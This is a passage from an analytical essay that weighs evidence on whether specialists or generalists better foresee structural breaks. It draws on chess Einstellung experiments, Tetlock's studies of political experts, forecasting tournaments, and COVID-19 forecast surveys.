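Every expert could find the three-move win when the familiar win was removed from the position. When the familiar win was available, masters did about as well as club players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that its presence lowered performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so large that the weaker player would normally have no chance in a game. Twelve other experts who were shown both solutions did not expect such a strong effect. They guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate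 masters would find the shorter win.

The players who missed the better solution had looked for one. They searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as the players who found it, and then settled for the familiar solution. They had no sign that they were wrong, because the familiar solution also won the game.

This is strong evidence that knowledge can keep an expert from seeing a better answer, but poor evidence that less knowledge would help. The comparison with club players is between experts on the harder version of the problem and weaker players on the easier one. On the same problem, the more expert players did better at every level tested. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the harder version to some players below candidate master, and all of them failed. A second experiment, with four more positions and 36 new players, had the same ordering: international masters and grandmasters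 found 92% of the better moves, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%.

The third chess experiment most closely resembles a structural break. It used twelve players who specialised in the opening from which the positions came. They all knew a standard plan and knew that it fails when a certain bishop stands on a different square. In the critical position the bishop stood on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and the other seven players all missed it. Most of the players considered the plan but rejected it because of an exception that no longer applied.

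Everyone in that experiment was a specialist, so it can't show whether an outsider would have seen the answer. Another chess study makes that seem unlikely. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), players of similar general strength worked on positions from inside and outside their favourite openings. In positions from their own openings, they performed like players about one standard deviation stronger.

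### Does this carry over to politics?

The greatest chess experts were the hardest to fool, but this may not hold for specialists in other fields, because a grandmaster's title rests on results. Larrick and Feiler argue that real expertise develops only where events are predictable enough to learn from and people get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters have both, and when they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players are also almost perfectly calibrated. Political forecasters wait much longer for outcomes, which are often ambiguous, and many political situations have no close precedent. A government trying to identify its best specialists on Iran has only their credentials and reputations to go by, and their reputations may not reflect how accurate they are.

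Slow feedback could also make specialists more rigid than these experiments suggest. A bridge player who tries the old bidding under new rules finds out within minutes that it doesn't work, but a specialist on deterrence could use an outdated rule for twenty years without a war to test it. That would make it easier for some political experts to keep defending a favourite theory after it has failed, and for economists to keep revising their forecasts too slowly. On the other hand, the chess players gave up after a few seconds, while an analyst has months to reconsider and colleagues who may disagree.

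A larger difference from forecasting is that most of these experiments measure problem solving. A chess player either finds the move or misses it, whereas a forecaster can give a possible break a 20% chance. The first two chess experiments also had no penalty for false alarms. Whenever a familiar winning move was on the board, a better one was there too, so a player who distrusted every familiar move would have been right every time. In politics, where the familiar answer is usually correct, the same distrust would produce many false alarms.

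The experiments with coloured balls measured probabilities and penalised false alarms. But participants were told the chance of a switch and exactly what the world would be like after it, and specialists in war or politics know neither.

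## What did Tetlock's studies of political experts find?

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts how probable various future events were, then waiting to see what happened. He published the main results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The 284 participants, who answered anonymously, were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work involved some forecasting. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience in their field. Most of their forecasts had come due by 2003.

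The standard question offered three outcomes. A forecaster might judge whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Forecasters divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant a 70% chance. Tetlock then scored their calibration and discrimination.

Accounts of the study give different totals for the number of predictions. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives about 28,000, while a review in Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* gives 82,361. Both are probably right, because the larger total seems to count every probability and the smaller one every answer. An answer to a three-way question contains three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

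### Inside and outside their own fields

Every participant was an expert in some field, and Tetlock asked them to forecast outside that field as well as within it. A specialist on the Soviet Union, for example, might also have to forecast Canadian politics. Tetlock called those forecasting outside their field "dilettantes", but they were well-informed professionals, and they are the generalists in this comparison.

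Specialists did no better than the dilettantes, though both did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But a simple rule predicting that recent trends would continue was slightly more accurate than the average expert, and formal statistical models were the most accurate. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge stops improving political forecasts at roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and that a doctorate or professorship adds almost nothing beyond that.

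This is a poor result for specialists, but it doesn't show that generalists are better. It also averages over many topics and years, so it could hide a difference on the few questions where an old pattern broke down. Collins suspects that many participants answered the survey off the top of their heads, with little at stake, so the specialists may not have used everything they knew.

The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. About 15% of the outcomes they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the outcomes they called certain did not happen.

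### Too much change, not too little

According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, participants overestimated the probability of change and underestimated the probability of continuity, and the error was larger for specialists than for dilettantes. The claim that experts miss structural breaks implies the opposite bias, towards the status quo.

The form of the questions may explain part of this. In the examples above, the middle option is roughly the status quo and the other two are changes in opposite directions. A person who has no idea of the answer and splits the points evenly puts 67% on change, which is too much if change comes in 40% of cases. But specialists presumably knew more about their subjects than dilettantes did, so ignorance can't easily explain why the specialists' error was larger.

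Another possible reason is that specialists can think of more ways change could happen. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then divided the possibilities into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, and asked for a probability for each. The total averaged 158%. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. LeCompte reports that this effect was stronger for specialists than for dilettantes, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity.

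Adding more change to these specialists' forecasts would have made them less accurate on average, which counts against a general rule that specialists expect too little change. The specialists could still have missed the important changes, because an expert can predict coups in ten countries that have none and rule one out in an eleventh where one happens.

The direction of the error may also depend on how far ahead people look. In the same interview, Tetlock said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Most of the forecasts in the 2005 book covered five years or less, so they couldn't test his claim about the long term.

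### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some experts were consistently better than others. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no difference, but style of thinking did. Tetlock named the styles after a line of ancient Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had used: the fox knows many things, and the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog explains most events with a single theory, such as a Marxist, libertarian or environmental one, and forecasts with great confidence. A fox draws on several theories, does not fully trust any of them and often says "however".

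Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. As a group, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat forecasts that simply extended current trends. Knowledge seems to have hurt the hedgehogs, whose long-range forecasts were especially weak in their own fields. Menand wrote in *Everybody's an Expert*, his *New Yorker* review of the book, that knowing a lot can make a forecaster less reliable. The evidence supports this for hedgehogs, but for specialists in general it shows only that knowing a lot did not help.

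Hedgehogs scored badly mainly because they predicted too much change, even more than foxes did. They were rigidly attached to their theories, not to the status quo. A person convinced that public debt ruins economies may keep forecasting a crash for twenty years. In these data, the most stubborn experts were therefore biased toward predicting change, whereas people who claim that experts miss structural breaks tend to treat stubbornness and a preference for continuity as the same fault.

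This habit sometimes produced correct forecasts. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), credits hedgehogs with some of the boldest forecasts that came true, including civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They also made a great many bold forecasts that failed, such as a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries. Looking only at the successes would make hedgehogs seem good at predicting structural breaks.

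When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of the defences had already been considered, either in the book or in a 2010 journal symposium on its fifth anniversary. Tetlock had tried several scoring methods that would favour hedgehogs, including one that gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that proved right and another that allowed for the difficulty of the questions. LeCompte reports that no reasonable adjustment closed the gap. However, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average fox forecast, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out.

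Hedgehogs also revised their beliefs less than foxes did after a wrong forecast. Tetlock used the odds that experts had given in advance to calculate how far Bayes' rule required them to revise their beliefs once the outcome was known. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the required revision and hedgehogs made 19%. At those rates, if the rule required confidence in a theory to fall from 80% to 50%, a fox's confidence would fall to about 62% and a hedgehog's to about 74%. After a correct forecast, foxes made 60% of the required revision and hedgehogs made 80%.

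This is the book's best support for the idea that experts adjust too slowly when the world changes. But it concerns a style of thinking that an outsider with one big idea can also have.

### Explaining away the Soviet collapse

Tetlock's project grew out of the last years of the Soviet Union, when he watched advisers on the left and the right misjudge Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the collapse that followed. Many conservatives had been certain that the Soviet system was permanent, and many liberals that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool. The advisers explained their errors away, and hardly anyone on either side concluded that their theory was wrong.

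A passage on Alf Duran Corner gives Tetlock's explanation of why the Soviet collapse was hard to foresee. A forecaster had to believe both that Gorbachev sincerely wanted reform and that the Soviet economy was failing badly, and these beliefs seldom went together. Liberals found the first easier to believe, while conservatives were quicker to accept the second.

LeCompte lists seven ways experts defended failed forecasts. They said that the test was unfair, that an unlikely outside event had interfered, that the forecast had nearly come true, or that it was right but early. Others said that politics is unpredictable anyway, that they had erred on the safe side, or that they had been unlucky. Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did. An expert who had expected the Communist Party to keep power could combine several, arguing that hardliners nearly reversed everything in the August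 1991 coup, that nobody could have predicted a leader like Gorbachev, and that overrating a nuclear rival was safer than underrating it.

Any of these defences might be true. The coup could have gone differently, and a forecaster who gave the Soviet Union a 90% chance of surviving the decade might have been right about the odds. Experts who blame an unlikely outside event are claiming that the collapse was a rare shock and that the old way of estimating still works, and sometimes it does. Tetlock was suspicious because experts excused their own failed predictions as near misses, but almost none excused a rival whose prediction had narrowly failed. He also tried giving partial credit for near misses, but hedgehogs scored as well as foxes only when the credit was implausibly large.

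Experts were still using the same defences in 2004. In the book's opening chapter, reprinted in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock describes supporters of the Iraq war who said that the missing weapons would turn up, or that assuming they existed had been the right mistake to make.

American intelligence on the Soviet Union was not as bad as its reputation. A 1985 estimate, quoted in The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated*, described serious and worsening domestic problems but said they would not challenge Kremlin rule over the next five years or for the foreseeable future. The Soviet Union ended six years later, so the five-year forecast roughly held and the "foreseeable future" forecast failed. By 1989–91 the CIA considered the communist order finished. It warned repeatedly of a coup and predicted quite closely how the plotters would present it. Berkowitz, in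 *ELI Article Soviet Collapse*, also argues that the agencies did better than people believe. In Berkowitz's account, analysts first had to recognise a slow economic decline five to ten years ahead, and later to spot the shorter-term trends that could set off a crisis.

Both works were written to defend the agencies, and warnings are easier to find in old files once the outcome is known. Even so, the dated documents show that the specialists missed the break in 1985 but had largely recognised it before the state fell. They learned faster than the hedgehogs' rate of learning would suggest. Nobody scored generalists on the same questions, so the episode can't show whether outsiders would have seen the break sooner.

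### The dart-throwing chimp

*Expert Political Judgment* compared experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which stands for a forecaster who gives each of three outcomes an equal chance. The experts did better than the chimp on discrimination, because equal odds don't distinguish between outcomes at all. They did worse on calibration, according to Menand's *New Yorker* article, as quoted by Isegoria. Equal odds are hard to beat on calibration if each kind of outcome happens about a third of the time. Many people know the book only as the one in which experts did no better than the chimp.

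Tetlock has since corrected the popular summary that his book showed experts to be no better than chimps. In a later study of long-range forecasts, he and his colleagues write that the book showed experts struggling to outperform people from other fields and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. During the Brexit debate, the British politician Michael Gove cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed Brexit. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, and wrote a new preface to the book largely in response.

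The misreading is understandable, because Gardner and Tetlock themselves wrote in 2011 that the average expert was only a bit better than the chimp. An article Tetlock co-wrote, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Truth Is That Prediction Is Hard, Often Impossible*, limits the comparison to events five years ahead, where most experts are only marginally better.

In a post on Econlib (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the comparison was unfair because the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock deliberately left out "dumb questions" that any expert would get right, and the three options already excluded absurd answers, such as economic growth of a million per cent. Collins accepts this but thinks that the rule of continuing trends, which beat the experts, is a better standard than the chimp.

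### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The long-range forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 were a small part of the same project. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen scored them after the last deadlines passed in 2022.

In both years the forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border would move. They spent about an hour on the nuclear questions.

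The groups were very small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, and four of them counted as specialists because they said that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. Of the 34 people who took part in 1997, 11 counted as proliferation specialists and nine as specialists on borders and secession, and the same person could count as both. To count as specialists in 1997, people had to rate their own expertise at four or five out of five, which the form told them to do only if they had written on the subject.

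Of the countries on the nuclear list, India and Pakistan later tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years and India only in 1988, so five of the 42 questions came out as yes, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions came out as yes, a rate of 23%. Regions broke away from Sudan and Ethiopia, and borders changed between Ethiopia and Eritrea, Ethiopia and Somalia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, Russia and Georgia, Russia and Ukraine, Serbia and Croatia, and Serbia and Kosovo. A forecaster who expected in 1997 that the border between Russia and Ukraine would move was right by 2014, when Russia took Crimea.

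Most of these outcomes are rare shocks rather than proven structural breaks. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. That person was following programmes already under way. Five of the nine border changes involved states that had emerged from the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, both of which had broken up by 1997. The 1988 group answered before either collapse, but Tetlock didn't ask them about borders.

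### Better on bombs, no better on borders

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score someone would get by using the rate at which change later occurred as their forecast for every question, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Topic and years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | No-change forecast | Actual base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
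| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups generally beat the simple rules, which the experts in the 2005 book had not done. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

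The specialists' advantage is visible in the forecasts for individual countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, includes these average 25-year forecasts.

| Country | Tested a weapon after the forecast | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
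| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

The specialists gave higher figures to the countries that tested and mostly lower ones to those that didn't. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about half of their lead over 25 years comes from the countries that tested. Political scientist Etel Solingen, one of the commentators, suggests that the generalists reasoned from a broad theory in which threatened states arm themselves. Specialists also knew how sanctions, alliances and domestic politics hold states back. If so, the generalists relied too much on a single theory.

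Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, thinks expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that aren't obvious to everyone. Building a bomb takes known steps that a specialist can watch for. Borders change for too many different reasons, and few people can be experts on Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus. This is plausible, but both commentators knew the results before they explained them.

The proliferation result rests on very few events. Pakistan's tests in 1998 were a response to India's, so the specialists had in effect foreseen two developments, one in South Asia and one in North Korea. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate evidence, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases,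 with false alarms in 4% of the others. But Pakistan was the only listed country to test within five years of a forecast, so the 82% means that nine of eleven specialists were right about one country.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether the specialists' lead came from easy cases, such as Sweden and Brazil. The specialists stayed ahead when the researchers counted only the countries that tested, when they added Iran, and when they then added Iraq, Syria and Libya. The advantage grew slightly when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, because the specialists had given Iran a higher chance of proliferating.

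### Which way did they miss?

Specialists on nuclear weapons overestimated proliferation less than generalists did, even though specialists have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. Over 25 years, the specialists' forecasts were four percentage points too high on average, compared with six for the generalists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time. The rate for generalists was 45%.

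Both groups expected too little change in borders. Over 25 years, the specialists' forecasts were four percentage points too low and the generalists' were three points too low. The specialists behaved a little as the claim about structural breaks predicts. For borders that changed within five years, they had given an average chance of change of 28%, against 37% from the generalists. Over ten years the figures were 37% and 46%. Both groups gave nearly the same low chances to borders that did not change, so the generalists' slightly higher forecasts for those that did change came with few extra false alarms. With only nine specialists, and four border changes in the first five years, this is weak evidence at most.

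Both specialists and non-specialists expected too many nuclear states and too few new borders. Predicting more change on both subjects would therefore have improved the border forecasts but made the nuclear ones worse.

The study also bears on Tetlock's remark that people underrate change in the long term. One possible cause is that they don't add up risk properly. If an event has a 20% chance in any five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once is

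1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years, and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25 years.

Forecasters who began with 10% or more mostly raised their later figures by less than this formula requires, though the proliferation specialists came closest to meeting it. Yet the forecasts as a whole did not shift from predicting too much change to predicting too little at the longer range. Nuclear forecasts were two percentage points too high over five years and six too high over 25, while border forecasts were three too low over both periods.

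The formula assumes that the risk is the same in every period, which would be false if there were a structural break. Tetlock and colleagues say their best forecasters may have been well adapted to a stable world, and would therefore be more vulnerable to a sudden surge of change. They could not test this because their data contain no such surge.

The answer scale was also too coarse for small risks. It ran in steps of ten percentage points, and forecasters had to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A person who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons gave the same answer as one who thought it impossible.

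### Believers in a transformed world

In 1997 Tetlock also asked whether world politics was going through a transformation that would make the old rules of power irrelevant, or whether those rules would continue to hold. This comes close to asking people whether they thought they were living through a structural break. On a nine-point scale where nine meant full belief in continuity, proliferation specialists averaged 5.8 and generalists 5.6, so at least in this group, specialists were hardly more attached to the old rules.

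People who expected the old rules to continue did see less risk of nuclear war than those who expected a transformation, over every period from 10 to 100 years, which surprised the researchers. The more accurate forecasters tended to see deterrence as robust, to count fewer close calls in the Cold War and to know more about proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues don't list a belief in transformation or continuity among those traits. Since no nuclear war broke out by 2022, lower forecasts automatically scored better, which would have given believers in continuity some advantage. The absence of a single event is weak evidence about who was right about world politics.

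The same problem affects the specialists' good record on nuclear war. In 1997 they put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. Over 10 and 25 years combined, the specialists' Brier score was 0.01 and the generalists' was 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists' score rose to 0.85 and the generalists' to 0.73, so the generalists would have scored better. For risks of this kind they recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

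The specialists put the chance of nuclear war over 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. Both groups therefore thought war was unlikely, and nobody knows which estimate was closer to the true risk.

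## Do generalists beat specialists in forecasting tournaments?

Much of the case that generalists forecast better than specialists comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that Tetlock entered a few years after *Expert Political Judgment*. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for US intelligence agencies, began the four-year contest in 2011. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* explains that IARPA wanted new ways to produce accurate forecasts and chose five teams from universities and industry. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project.

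### How the tournament worked

The project signed up thousands of volunteers. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* mentions a plumber and a mathematics professor among the best of them. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, more than 200 according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), on subjects such as the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. The questions covered short periods. The 139 behind the best-known result, from the tournament's third year, all ran between August 2013 and the early summer of 2014.

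IARPA calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open, so forecasters did better if they reached the right answer earlier. Suppose two people start at 50% on a question that stays open for 100 days and ends in a yes. The one who moves to 90% after ten days averages 0.034, while the one who moves to 90% after ninety days averages 0.226 (lower is better). A forecaster can therefore do well by recognising a change soon after it begins, without having foreseen it.

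Each year the Good Judgment Project gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of superforecaster and put them in teams together. They then became more accurate instead of slipping back towards the average, which suggests that they had earned the title through skill as well as luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project as a whole beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. After that, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams.

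Part of this success came from the way the researchers combined forecasts. In their best method, called All Surveys Logit, they took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile. They then "extremized" the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. Ten people who each hold a different piece of evidence may all say 70%, when somebody who had all ten pieces would say 90%. A common formula for the push is

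pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled forecast and a is a number above 1. If a is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, and a forecast of 10% becomes about 1%.

Extremizing, which moves the crowd's forecast closer to 0% or 100%, helps only if the crowd is too cautious. If a 10% forecast is moved to 1% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score improves from 0.01 to almost zero. If the event does happen, the score worsens from 0.81 to 0.98. This change improves the average score only if events that the crowd calls 10% likely happen less than about 6% of the time. Researchers use past questions to decide how far to move forecasts, so a structural break that made surprises more common could cause extremizing to make forecasts worse.

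### Did superforecasters beat the spies by 30%?

In November 2013 David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. People usually trace the figure to an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of the tournament, and colleagues. That study can't be the column's only source, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when Ignatius wrote. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wonder in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* whether Ignatius had seen results from the year before. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that now offers superforecasters' predictions.

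Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with a prediction market that the agencies ran for their own analysts. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and All Surveys Logit scored 34.7% better, at 0.15.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, went back to the study and concluded that people had misread it. The project also ran an ordinary prediction market for its volunteers, so Goldstein and colleagues could compare one market with another. Leech and Yagudin's reading gives three quite different results, depending on how the project combined its forecasts:

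| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best pooling method (All Surveys Logit) | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The later article *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) puts the advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. AI Impacts quotes a remark from inside the project that supports this reading. According to the remark, the project led the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market. If so, volunteers with internet access did about as well as analysts with access to secrets when both groups traded in markets.

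None of the comparisons used a pool made up only of superforecasters, as Good Judgment confirmed. Leech and Yagudin first wrote that superforecasters had beaten the analysts, then corrected themselves after a reader objected that the winning pool drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues also chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how all the methods scored, which biases the comparison in its favor, though they reply that several other methods scored within 2% of it.

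Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no data show whether any single superforecaster was more accurate than any single analyst. They argue, however, that a market of superforecasters would probably have beaten a market of analysts. In the project's third year, All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market by 34.7%. In the fourth year, the project opened a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. The inference is reasonable and answers the complaint about unequal methods, but it combines results from two years with different questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the superforecasters' market was as accurate as All Surveys Logit.

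Even if the inference is right, superforecasters have the advantage of being selected for accuracy. The agencies could also have picked the top 2% of their own analysts and put them in teams.

### Were the analysts working as specialists?

Christian Ruhl, co-author of a Perry World House paper on forecasting, pointed out in reply to Leech and Yagudin that the analysts may not have been answering questions in their own fields. For example, an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts picked their own questions, so they may have stayed within their fields or treated the market as a game and a break from their usual work. Outsiders can't check because much of the record is classified. If most analysts forecast outside their fields, the study mainly compared one group of generalists with another.

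Analysts mainly write reports rather than trade in markets. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. But the reports contained phrases such as "it is likely that", so five other analysts had to convert the words into percentages. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that these readers' own forecasting accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the percentages they drew from the reports. The reports' apparent accuracy therefore depended on who read them, and it remains unclear how well specialists forecast in their normal work.

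### Doctors and amateurs on disease

The evidence on infectious disease is better, because researchers recorded who had a background in health. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that ran from January 2019 to March 2020, with 562 participants and 61 questions about 19 diseases. A typical question asked how many cases a country would report by a certain date, and stayed open for about a month. Just over half of the participants worked in public health and another 15% in other health fields. The company Hypermind also invited 132 people who had done well in its prediction markets on politics and business, and only 11 of them had any background in health.

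Health professionals made up 69% of the participants and took seven of the top ten places, which is about their share. Hypermind's forecasters made up 23% and took five, but with so few places that could be luck. The winner was one of the five public-health professionals in the Hypermind group.

Leech and Yagudin report that in a follow-up comparing the two crowds directly, the experienced forecasters were only about 3% more accurate than the experts, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting contest, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their colleagues.

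The pooling method mattered far more than the choice of people. The median participant did no better than someone who gave every option the same chance. The simple average of everybody's forecasts scored 0.331, and Sell and colleagues' full pooling method scored 0.245 on the same questions, a 26% improvement from the same participants. Most questions had three or more options, so these scores aren't comparable with the analysts'. The improvement makes Leech and Yagudin's explanation of the 34.7% gap more believable.

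COVID-19 appeared while the contest was still running, and the last round dealt largely with it. Sell and colleagues report that the crowd correctly predicted explosive growth, though with some uncertainty while testing was poor. They didn't publish separate scores for health professionals and generalists on those questions, so the comparison that would best test the claim about experts is missing. The question writers also had trouble anticipating the scale of events, and Sell and colleagues admit that in several cases their answer options should have gone higher.

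### Forecasts from the first weeks of the pandemic

COVID-19 was arguably a rare shock rather than a structural break, since new viruses had caused pandemics before. But everyone had to forecast a situation they had not worked in, and surveys from spring 2020 show how well specialists and non-specialists did.

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Everyone gave four estimates for the end of the year. The table shows the median answers, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test.

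| Estimate for the end of 2020 | Experts | Most numerate public | All public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |

All three groups greatly underestimated deaths and infections, and the experts came closest on every question. The numerate members of the public nearly matched the experts on deaths, but only because they made two errors that cancelled out. They expected far too few infections and far too high a death rate among those infected. Their median answers were 800,000 infections and 30 deaths per 1,000 infections, which multiply to 24,000 deaths.

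Participants also gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about three of the four ranges would have contained it. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 of the numerate public's. The experts were overconfident, as in Tetlock's early studies, but the public was much more so.

Recchia and colleagues' results go against the idea that outsiders adjust faster, with two reservations. Members of the public, even numerate ones, are not the well-informed generalists in the claim about experts, and nobody had picked them for accuracy. The "experts" were also a loose group, recruited through social media, that included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists.

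*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, another British survey, found the same pattern in March 2020. Healthcare workers made better predictions than other people, but both groups underestimated the pandemic's size and length. In later contests in Britain, Germany and Poland, human forecasters beat statistical models on cases but not on deaths. According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, which reviews these contests, the results were the same when researchers counted only self-declared experts.

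In one comparison, generalists on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, beat a panel of experts at predicting American covid-19 cases and deaths, according to an article from the Institute for Progress. The article also credits an anonymous Metaculus user with one of the earliest warnings about the virus, when many public-health experts were playing it down. But a site with many users will usually contain someone who raised the alarm early, and the article gives no count of false alarms. Another of the article's examples favours the specialists. American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, and Metaculus users didn't put it above 50% until mid-February 2022.

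### Do tournaments test breaks at all?

The status quo often holds in tournament questions. In an early 2026 Metaculus contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no, compared with about 70% across the whole site. A no usually means the status quo held, but not always, because some questions ask whether something will continue.

These figures are much lower than in the conflict data, where 87% of monthly country records show no deaths. Question writers prefer questions whose answers are in doubt. If 67% of questions resolve "no", a person who always predicted "no" with certainty would have a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Always predicting no change would therefore score much worse in a tournament than in an ordinary year of world politics.

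Few of the changes that forecasters predict in a tournament are structural breaks, though. One question in the 2026 contest was about the average US petrol price in April. That price can move a long way in four months without any change in how the oil market works. If a break does come, forecasters get new questions every few weeks and can adjust, so the contest mostly measures how quickly they catch up. A government planning for the next ten years needs to know who would have foreseen the break.

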